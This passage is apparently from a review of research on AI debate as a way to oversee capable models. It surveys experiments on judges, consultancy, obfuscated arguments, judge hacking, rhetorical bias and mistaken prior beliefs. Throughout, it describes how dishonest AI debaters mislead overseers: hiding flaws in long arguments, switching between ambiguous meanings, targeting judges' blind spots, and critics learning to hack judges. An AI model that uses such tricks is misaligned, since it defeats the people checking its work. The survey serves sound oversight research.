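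A short debate can settle a very large question in this way. Suppose Alice must state how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points out which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number. To catch the error, the judge only has to do some arithmetic and test whether that number is prime.

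In theory, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any problem in the class PSPACE with the help of perfect debaters. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the honest debater might need an impossibly long computation to win, and they design versions of debate in which a manageable computation is enough.

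Human judges may also fall short of the ideal. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The agents agree that an object is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that there is only one such functor and that it has only one left adjoint. A judge who knows none of these terms can still conclude that there is only one such object. The judge can check whether the claims are coherent but not whether they are plausible. The researchers expect readers to feel uneasy about relying on coherence alone, and they leave open whether people can check it well enough.

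Debate also needs something that the debaters cannot lie about. Two agents can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the judge the coin. In a first test, the agents argued about which digit a handwritten image showed, and a simple image classifier acted as judge. The agents could reveal only six pixels between them, and could not falsify any. The classifier identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, but the honest agent won 88.9% of the debates. The honest agent won only 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, so much of the benefit came from making the liar commit to one digit.

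In 2018, few AI systems were better than people at anything worth debating. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, so that they would know more than the judge rather than think better. In most later experiments, this information has been a long story that only the debaters can read.

### Arguments that did not help

The first of these experiments did not show a benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used QuALITY, which contains multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. Fourteen experienced writers argued for a right or a wrong answer to each question and chose up to three short excerpts as support. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers, and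 could look through the text during that time.

Across three groups of questions, the workers' accuracy was 63% to 70% with the story alone, 72% to 74% with the excerpts added, and 68% to 72% with the arguments added as well. In every group, adding the arguments to the excerpts lowered accuracy slightly. The excerpts helped even though half of them came from writers defending a wrong answer.

Argument length was also a misleading cue. For every ten extra words in an argument, workers chose its answer about 1.2 percentage points more often, although arguments for right and wrong answers were equally long. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them.

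Arguments still did not measurably improve judges' accuracy even when each argument received a reply. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had writers add the replies and gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes. The judges chose correctly 72.2% of the time with the arguments and replies, and 74.8% with only the excerpts and the story, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

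One question was about the main concern of an alien ship. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted a real line in which the ship mentions its "masters", and inferred that these were bounty hunters. The reply was that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This is a good refutation, but a judge who had the story could have found it by checking the text.

### Human debaters and certified quotations

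In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software highlighted as genuine. The judge could ask questions and, after every round, gave a probability for each answer. Continuing the debate brought the judge a small penalty.

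Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a single expert had twice the space of each debater. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers introduced consultancy partway through, when the mix of participants had changed, so the comparison is less reliable than in a fully randomised experiment.

Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, which also hurt the judge's score because the scoring rule penalized confident mistakes. The score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round, so answering "50%" and stopping at once would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Although they usually picked the right answer in consultancies, they would have scored better on average by answering "50%" immediately.

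Judges saw more of the story in consultancies than in debates, 5.8% on average compared with 3.5%, but they often lacked the passage that would have settled the question. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 in the experts' role, still with human judges, and found no advantage for debate (judges were right 78% of the time, compared with 80% for consultancy). GPT-4 was a poor debater that often repeated quotations. It was also unconvincing when it defended a wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it defended a right answer.

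### More persuasive debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, produced better debates with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, the model wrote 16 arguments, and another copy, which could not see the story, picked the one it considered most likely to persuade a judge. Debates lasted three rounds. In the main test, 21 trained human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

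| Experts and judges | Judge without help | Consultancy | Debate | With the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts, human judges | about 50% (guessing) | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo experts, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo experts, AI judge | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The 60% figure comes from a separate set of questions, so the gain over unaided judges is approximate. The figure also suggests that people could sometimes guess which answer was more plausible without reading the story.

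Khan and colleagues then compared 20 AI debaters of varying skill in a tournament. They gave each debater two Elo ratings, the kind that chess players have, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong answers. If the right side's rating is $d$ points higher than the wrong side's, it wins with probability

$$P(\text{right side wins})=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A side with a 200-point lead is expected to win about 76% of the time. The right side's lead grew as debaters became more skilled, so judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Had skill raised both sides' ratings equally, accuracy would not have improved. People were also less accurate when they judged debates between weaker models.

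In consultancy, by contrast, as the researchers selected more persuasive consultants, those defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. Selecting for approval made answers more misleading when one model spoke alone, as it had in the experiments on training, but it helped the judge when an opponent could reply.

This is encouraging, though picking the best of 16 arguments is much milder than training a model over thousands of rounds to win. Developers had also trained these models to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending falsehoods. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Irving co-wrote in 2025, would need evidence from training, because one of its four main claims is that a system that has become good at debate is therefore mostly honest. Khan and colleagues did not train their debaters to win. Ansh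 Radhakrishnan did in 2023, with questions from the same collection of stories, and reported promising results, but those debates lasted a single turn and had no human judges.

### What the quotations and the opponent each contributed

Judges in these experiments could do little source monitoring. They knew that one debater was defending a wrong answer, but they had no information about the debaters' track records or motives that would show which one. They could also do little plausibility checking because the events were fictional, so they had to rely mainly on the text of the debate.

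Judges did not need to trust anyone for the quoted parts of the text, because Khan and colleagues had software search the story for each quotation, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and mark it as verified or unverified. In a survey of 16 of their human judges, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. Tests with an AI judge support that approach, since free argument helped the wrong side more than the right side. The AI judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue.

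Verifying a quotation shows only that the words are in the story. The line about the ship's "masters" was genuine, but the conclusion about bounty hunters was wrong. A consultant can also mislead by quoting accurately but leaving out the sentence that changes the meaning, much as an AI can use accurate claims to mislead people about conspiracy theories.

The opponent supplies what the other side left out. Debate beat consultancy by ten points in both experiments with human judges, and because consultants could also use verified quotations, most of that advantage comes from having an opponent. The judge still has to check coherence by comparing each claim with the quotations and noticing conflicts, but someone else now finds the passages to compare.

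An opponent also makes the absence of contrary evidence informative. In a consultancy, that absence may mean that there is none or that the consultant is hiding it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an opponent produces a contrary quotation for 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones. If no quotation appears, the odds that the claim is false are multiplied by 0.2/0.9, so a 50% chance that it is false falls to 18%. If the opponent produced a quotation for only 40% of false claims, and still for 10% of true ones, the chance would fall only to 40%.

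In 67% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen quotations badly. More skilful debaters could correct this, but they could do less about the judges' own lapses, such as overlooking evidence already in the debate, which contributed to 25% of the errors.

The same experiments help to explain why Parrish's debates failed. Michael and colleagues suggested three reasons: Parrish's judges could not ask questions, the debaters faced only one reply, and the judges could look at the story. In Khan's debates, questions from the judge made no difference to accuracy, and a fixed limit of three rounds did not prevent success. The most likely explanation is therefore that Parrish's judges could look at the story. Judges who cannot read it have to use what the debaters show them, and their baseline accuracy is much lower, so a debate can improve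 it more.

### When the judge can see everything

A more capable AI system might show the judge everything, and the judge might still be unable to follow. Khan and colleagues found no benefit from debate when they hid nothing from the judge and had GPT-4 argue before a weaker AI, Claude 2.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a Google DeepMind paper, compared the two kinds of gap across nine tasks. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and four AI models of different strengths judged. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. When the judges could not see an article, all but the weakest did better with debate than unaided, though giving them the article worked better still.

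The gain over unaided answers mostly disappeared on questions in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, where nothing was hidden from the judge. GPT-3.5 improved slightly, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear change, and the weakest judge did worse with a debate than without one. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse, but it was judging copies of itself. The researchers suspect that models judge debates badly because developers train them mainly to answer questions directly.

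In a variant closer to ordinary use, a consultant defended whichever answer it thought correct. On the questions with nothing hidden, it was right 84% of the time, and judges found it as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, judges caught many more of its errors but also rejected more of its right answers. Catching errors probably matters more for training than accepting every right answer.

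*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines when an opponent helps a judge who can see everything. Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic that was free to agree or disagree commented on it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The proposer always defended its own answer, which made consultancy a fairer comparison than when half of the consultants have to defend a falsehood.

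In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, and the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

Those two judges also used the critic badly. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had checked the solution itself 67% to 82% of the time. With a critic, this fell to between 16% and 31%. It summarised the critic's statements as testimony, while the more successful judges treated them as claims to check. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and weak critics were always paired with careless judges, so the experiment cannot show which problem mattered more.

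A useful critic gave the judge something to check, such as an input on which the program fails. If the judge can work out what the program does with that input, it serves roughly the same purpose as a verified quotation from a story. Without such evidence, or if the judge can't interpret it, the judge has to trust one speaker or the other.

Further rebuttals added no benefit beyond the critic's first comment. More rounds had not clearly helped AI judges in the two 2024 studies either. These results fit poorly with the original theory, in which debate works by narrowing a large disagreement step by step. So far the evidence supports having a critic more than it supports a long debate. People may benefit more from extra rounds, since Michael and colleagues' judges had stopped after the first round in a quarter of the human debates they got wrong. Training might also teach debaters to use the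 rounds better.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* calls hidden information a poor proxy for a gap in ability and proposes that models collaborate instead of competing. Two models work together to find where they disagree, and either can change its answer. On expert-level questions, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate. But the method assumes that both models are honestly looking for the truth, so the result is little evidence about the case for which Irving and colleagues designed debate, in which one model may be trying to mislead the judge.

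## Debates with hidden flaws and misleading rhetoric

In the debates about hidden stories, an honest debater could often defeat a false claim by finding the right passage, but on many subjects no such passage exists. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 in which the judges' difficulty was understanding the subject. People played both debaters, standing in for highly capable AI systems.

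### Ambiguity and cross-examination

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts (it stays the same). The team wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

At first the debaters wrote free text, and the debates were unreliable even when able, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters pretended not to understand a question or answered it with another question, as the lying agents in *RogueAI* did. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. A liar could also divide the problem misleadingly and then make only true claims about the parts.

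Barnes and colleagues therefore gave the debates a stricter structure. Each side supported its answer with a few short claims, the other side objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with just one disputed objection. The judge decided the whole debate on its last and narrowest disagreement.

Liars then began to exploit ambiguous terms. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the tub overflow, while if it means the ice and the trapped air together, the displacement stays the same. The liar switched between these meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked. Honest debaters could not reliably explain the switch within the 250 characters allowed for each argument.

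The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. Suppose a liar claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. The liar counts three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10", counting 5 twice. The honest debater asks the earlier copy whether "between" includes 5, and the copy has to answer without knowing which claim the honest debater will attack. If it says yes, the two ranges overlap and the total is wrong, and if it says no, the second count is wrong because only 7 is left. If several copies disagree, the honest debater can show the judge their answers.

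Cross-examination turns an ambiguity that only an expert would notice into a contradiction that anyone can see. It suits AI better than people, because a developer can restart a model from any earlier point in a conversation. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, it also extends the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long.

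The evidence from these debates is informal. The team looked for ways a debate could fail and changed the rules when it found one, so it collected instructive examples but did not estimate how often liars won.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Cross-examination doesn't help an honest debater who has no idea where the flaw is. Elizabeth Barnes argued both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that water from one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, because without friction it would make a perpetual motion machine possible. But she could not find the mistake.

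In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion with only a few wrong steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could apparently construct such arguments for every physics question the team had been studying.

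A liar who has to defend a false claim F can use logic to hide the flaw in the argument. The liar picks a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, and claims that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Since F is false, exactly one of these two claims is false, but neither debater knows which. The liar can then divide each claim again, using a slightly different split that never produces a false claim from a true one. After ten rounds there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ small claims, and exactly one of them is false.

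An honest debater who can only guess which half to challenge in each round will reach the false claim in one debate out of 1,024. Checking claims at random is not much better. If the judge checks 100 of them, the chance of missing the false one is

$$1-\frac{100}{1024}\approx 90\%$$

An honest argument of the same length would always pass the check, so finding no error multiplies the odds that the conclusion is false by only 0.9, which lowers a 50% chance to 47%. The judge would have to check 973 claims to have a 95% chance of catching the flaw. After 20 rounds there would be about a million claims, and a check of 100 would almost never catch it.

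In a debate about a story, if an opponent doesn't produce a contrary quotation, that is evidence that there isn't one. When an argument's flaw is hidden, the honest debater can only insist that some step must be wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate a hidden flaw with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known not to be prime. A liar claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. An opponent who could always tell which half of the claim was false could factor the number, which is extremely hard. They concede that this example is too easy to see through. The honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime, so a failure to find a factor proves little.

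The dishonest physics arguments were harder to dismiss because honest arguments were long too. One honest argument had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a general reason for this length. An AI system may have a short argument in its own terms, but a version that people can judge step by step may be too long for the system to produce.

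A losing debater also has reason to complicate the debate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares this to Go, where players who are behind complicate the position, hoping something will go their way.

It is unclear how common the problem would be in practice. Barnes and Christiano's team had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, and better debaters might find some of them. In the debates about stories, Khan and colleagues attributed only 9% of wrong verdicts to debates that even an attentive judge would have found hard to follow, but the honest debaters could search the whole story for evidence.

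### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then chooses an estimate to dispute, and the debate continues with that smaller claim.

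In a simplified version of the earlier example, the estimator can give each of the 1,024 claims a 99.9% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 36%, so the argument fails to establish its conclusion. To defend the argument, the liar would have to show that a particular estimate is too low, and a liar who doesn't know where the flaw is cannot do this reliably.

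The same estimates would also defeat an honest prover whose 1,024 claims are all true. That prover would have to show that 99.9% should have been 100%, a difference too small to demonstrate. The guarantee therefore covers only claims with a stable argument, whose conclusion does not change when the estimates are slightly off. A long chain in which every link must hold is unstable, but a conclusion that rests on many separate observations is usually more stable because it survives if a few of them are doubtful.

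For claims with stable arguments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses. In earlier versions of debate, a dishonest debater could use little computation to force the honest one to solve an impossibly hard problem. The theorem assumes that the debaters play well, which training would have to teach them to do, and that the judge settles the smallest questions correctly.

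How useful this is depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. Barnes and Christiano were pessimistic about a similar condition, believing that many important decisions have no justification short enough, or robust enough, for people to verify through debate.

### Why systematic errors are worse than random ones

Breaking a debate into small steps makes the outcome depend heavily on the judge's answer to the last one. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata examine this weakness in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). As Carro and colleagues summarise their argument, systematic errors by the judge could allow dishonest debaters to win. The judge has to be reliable on the worst claims a debater can steer the debate towards, not just accurate on average.

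Suppose a judge gets 2% of small physics questions wrong. If these are random slips, a liar whose false step reaches the judge will get away with it 2% of the time. Asking the judge three times and taking the majority verdict would cut this to about 0.1% if the slips are independent.

Now suppose the judge always gets the same 2% of questions wrong, perhaps because they depend on the difference between mass and weight. Asking again makes no difference. The liar also chooses where to put the false step. If there are 100 possible places, and each has an independent 2% chance of falling in the judge's blind spot, the chance that at least one does is

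$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 87\%$$

If a dishonest debater puts a false step in one of the judge's blind spots, the judge will approve it even when the honest opponent points directly to it. A longer debate gives the dishonest debater more places to put that step. The dishonest debater has to learn where the blind spots are, but training over many thousands of debates would provide plenty of opportunity.

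Hilton and Irving, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, also consider such errors a weak point of debate. They discuss rule changes that would partly compensate for the errors, as long as not too many of them are in unknown places. Diverse panels of judges might also help if the judges have different blind spots.

### Rhetoric in debates about detective stories

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric causes systematic errors in human judges. They had language models debate four short detective stories with known solutions, each in six turns. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In one story, a school's star quarterback disappears before an important game because his mother, who thinks football is dangerous, has locked him in a room. She says that he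 left his packed lunch at home, but it is in his locker. The side accusing an innocent suspect argued that the boy was responsible for his own disappearance.

The debaters could interpret the facts but not invent any, and the judges had not read the story. The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's arguments using one of four techniques:

- Anchoring means treating a fact from the opening as the standard against which to weigh everything else.
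- Fallacies are errors of reasoning, such as pretending that there are only two possible explanations.
- Jargon presents ordinary evidence in legal or technical language.
- Added length means giving an extra reason, with supporting facts.

They applied each technique to the right side and to the wrong side of each story, in two versions. With the four original debates, this made 68 debates. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents if they identified the culprit.

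Overall, the techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single technique had a statistically significant effect, and the effects did not clearly differ between techniques.

| Technique | Shift towards the side using it (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
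| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Added length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

The estimate for length is the largest and the hardest to interpret as a bias, because the longer arguments contained an additional relevant reason, and a judge may sensibly give that some weight.

Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away from it. Otherwise they generated it again. Because of this selection, a debater who only added jargon would probably gain less than these results suggest. But training a model to win debates also selects arguments that sway the judge, and does so far more thoroughly. The experiment cannot show whether training would produce these particular techniques, because the researchers instructed the models to use them.

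The judges found the stories hard, so rhetoric could sway them more. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so on average they did little better than guessing. Near 50%, a shift of 8.6 points multiplies the odds of a verdict by about 1.4. If rhetoric changed the odds by the same factor in an easier debate, where judges would otherwise be right 90% of the time, it would lower their accuracy to roughly 86%.

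The 22-point difference between speaking first and second is larger than the effect of any technique. However, the culprit's accuser spoke first in the same two stories in every version, and second in the other two. The stories in which the accuser spoke first may have been easier, and four stories are too few to rule this out.

Most judges did not recognise the manipulation. When asked after the verdict, 30% correctly named the side that had used a technique and 11% identified the technique. Judges who correctly named that side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the rhetoric may have protected them, but the question came after the verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

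### Can an opponent expose the tricks?

A supporter of debate could reply that exposing a fallacy is the opponent's job. Liu and colleagues write that rhetoric can influence verdicts even when the other side can respond, but the opponents in their experiment never saw the added fallacies or jargon. They rewrote only the manipulated side's turns and kept the other side's turns from the original debate, so the replies addressed only the substance of the case. A fairer test would let the opponent read the rewritten argument before replying.

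Exposing a flaw also does not help if the judge fails to recognise it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* examines 24 debates in which the strongest AI judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, reached the wrong verdict. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic problems, the judge's errors of logic caused the failure, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly. The other 12 debates were about questions designed around common misconceptions. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater persuaded the judge to accept a reading that suited its answer.

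These judges were AI models, and people might do better on simple logic. Still, the finding fits the claim in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) that debate helped the AI judges it tested only above a certain level of ability.

The opponent can use tricks too. In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic pointed out specific mistakes, but it also wrote in bold and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Without the length limit, accuracy collapsed during training. Kenton and colleagues also found that the critic easily swayed a weakened judge.

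Some researchers think the critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before responding and can adapt its attack. They allow the critic to lie because the developer keeps only the model's first answer after training and discards the critic's comments. On this view, the critic is like a defence lawyer, who argues for a client whether or not the client is guilty. They judge the training by whether the solutions improve, which they did. But the length limit on the critic's comments may also prevent it from explaining a subtle flaw.

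Other training experiments have had mixed results too. Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge. Having an opponent therefore seems to reduce judge hacking by the first speaker without removing the incentive to hack.

An honest opponent might do better to direct the judge to evidence than to complain about the other side's style. In the detective debates, 242 judges explained their verdicts. Those who focused on physical evidence, rather than on things like motive or opportunity, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The judges who focused on physical evidence may have been more careful, or had stories in which that evidence was clearer. Researchers could test whether the focus itself helps by telling randomly chosen judges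 to look for physical evidence before they decide.

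## Judges who start with a false belief, and panels of judges

The people who judged the detective stories had no opinion about the culprit before reading. On many real subjects, judges already believe a particular answer. If that belief is false, plausibility checking works against the debater who is right.

### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judges who start with a false belief, using 121 claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people who held mainstream scientific views about the pandemic and 34 sceptics. Each person judged several claims, first alone and again after three rounds with GPT-4o. The model either debated a copy of itself or acted as a consultant, and judges could ask questions in both cases.

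Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debates, though still poor. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and a judge who always answered "50%" would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies.

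Before the debates, the sceptics were right on 62% of the claims and people with mainstream views on 64%. A person's general attitude to the pandemic therefore hardly predicted whether they were wrong about a particular claim, so the sceptics were not a good sample of mistaken judges.

### Debates about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues chose subjects where a general belief matters more. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical developments that many people have not followed, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and the researchers collected 507 human judgements.

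Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements on the same topic, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it paid for research into such flights and lost interest when they proved unworkable. After reading a debate about the specific statements, they chose again.

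In this debate, one side pointed out that the airliner Concorde entered service in 1976. The other side replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't work. The reply is wrong, but it makes sense to a judge who believes that no such aircraft ever flew. Checking for coherence won't expose the error unless the judge also accepts the claim about Concorde, which the judge can't verify from the debate.

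In the main test with 92 people, accuracy on the specific statements rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among those who had started with the false general belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among the rest. With consultancy, accuracy stayed near 50% (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

The 92 people began below 50%, so they would have improved a little even by switching answers at random, but this explains only about a quarter of their gain. Nineteen people corrected a wrong answer and four gave up a right one, whereas random switching would have produced about 13 corrections and 10 new errors. Two other groups, who read a debate before discussing it with others, gained less. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48% to 59%.

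Judges who are right 59% of the time are far from reliable supervisors. If that rate holds whichever side is right, a verdict for a claim multiplies the odds that it is true by only about 1.4, and a developer who trained a model on such verdicts would reward the wrong side in about two debates out of five. Judges of debates about stories hidden from them were right 84% to 88% of the time. Their access to verified quotations probably explains much of the difference, although the debaters and questions differed too.

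### Keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones

Average accuracy can rise because judges correct mistakes or because they keep right answers they would otherwise have given up. Both studies report the figures needed to separate these two effects.

| | Wrong first answers that judges corrected | Right first answers that judges gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
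| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 16% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Judges who started with the wrong answer corrected it no more often after debate than after consultancy, even though half of the consultants argued for the wrong answer. Debate did better overall because judges who started with the right answer kept it more often.

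We would expect this from adding an opponent, because in a debate somebody always defends the judge's first answer, whether or not it is right. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges who started out wrong switched 75% of the time when a consultant argued for the right answer, and judges who started out right switched 51% of the time when a consultant argued for the wrong one. An opponent makes both kinds of switch less likely, so debate is better at keeping judges from being misled than at correcting their mistakes.

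Judges who started out confident in a wrong answer were the hardest to correct. When judges in the COVID-19 debates started with a wrong answer, they corrected it 62% of the time if their confidence was 40 or less out of 100, but only 33% of the time if it was above 70. Carro and colleagues found that less confident judges gained 4 to 5 percentage points more from debate, though a difference of that size could be due to chance in their sample.

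### Does a correction spread to related questions?

A judge might learn the answer to one question from a debate without revising the false belief behind it. To test this, Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate and then answer a different question on the same general topic. For example, people who read the debate about American policy on supersonic flight were then asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners once carried passengers should find a commercial flight more plausible.

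These people were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. The researchers suggest that the benefit carries over, since 58.4% is close to the 57.6% for people who answered the debated question. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so the result is also compatible with no benefit. A larger experiment would be worthwhile, because overseers can't arrange a debate about every claim an AI system makes.

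### How much the judges' confidence is worth

Consultancy made people much more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100 ("extremely confident"), while slightly fewer than half of them were right. Debate raised average confidence from 58 to 68. Ratings on this scale are not quite probabilities, but people were evidently overconfident after both consultancy and debate.

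People who were more confident after a debate were still somewhat more likely to be right. In a pool of people who had read debates, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75% of those whose confidence was at least 85. This confident group made up 27.6% of the pool, which implies that about 56% of the others were right. High confidence therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 in favour of the verdict being right. A developer could train only on the confident verdicts, but this would discard nearly three quarters of the data, and a quarter of the remaining verdicts would still be wrong.

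### Why most AI judges did not gain

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges they considered weaker than the debater. Of five commercial models, only GPT-5.2 clearly improved, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Three small open models did worse after reading the debates, and one, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72% to 48%.

The commercial models' training data probably included the relevant facts, so these models started between 84% and 93% and had little room to improve. The researchers also suspect that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is moderate. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too similar to the debater to benefit, and the small models may be too weak to evaluate its arguments. This explanation is tentative, because people presumably also face a large gap, yet they benefited.

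To create mistaken AI judges, the researchers instructed models to hold the false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. The researchers told each model to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so the results may depend on how each model balanced these two instructions. A model told to hold a false belief also differs from a judge who is really mistaken, because the model still has the correct information.

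Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges did better when given personas with the beliefs and backgrounds of the study's human participants. These judges were right after 78.5% of the COVID-19 debates, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for the same model without a persona. It is unclear why a persona should help, and Carro and colleagues saw no such advantage.

Although the AI judges did not gain from debate, the uninstructed commercial models were far more accurate than the human judges on Carro and colleagues' questions, both before and after the debates. But a judge that does well because it already knows the answer will be of little use on questions where only the debaters know it.

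### Majority votes

A developer could also show the same debate to several people and take a majority vote. If an odd number $n$ of judges decide independently, and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$P(\text{majority right})=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ judges are right, and the sum covers every case in which they form a majority. If seven judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 71% of the time. If each judge is right 59% of the time, as in Carro and colleagues' experiments, the panel would need about 49 judges for the majority to be right 90% of the time.

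The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that the majority vote of a large enough panel is almost certain to be right if each judge is right more than half the time, and almost certain to be wrong if each is right less than half the time. People who began with the false general belief were right 44.4% of the time after the main debates. A majority vote of seven independent judges with that accuracy would be right less often, 38% of the time.

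### Errors that judges share

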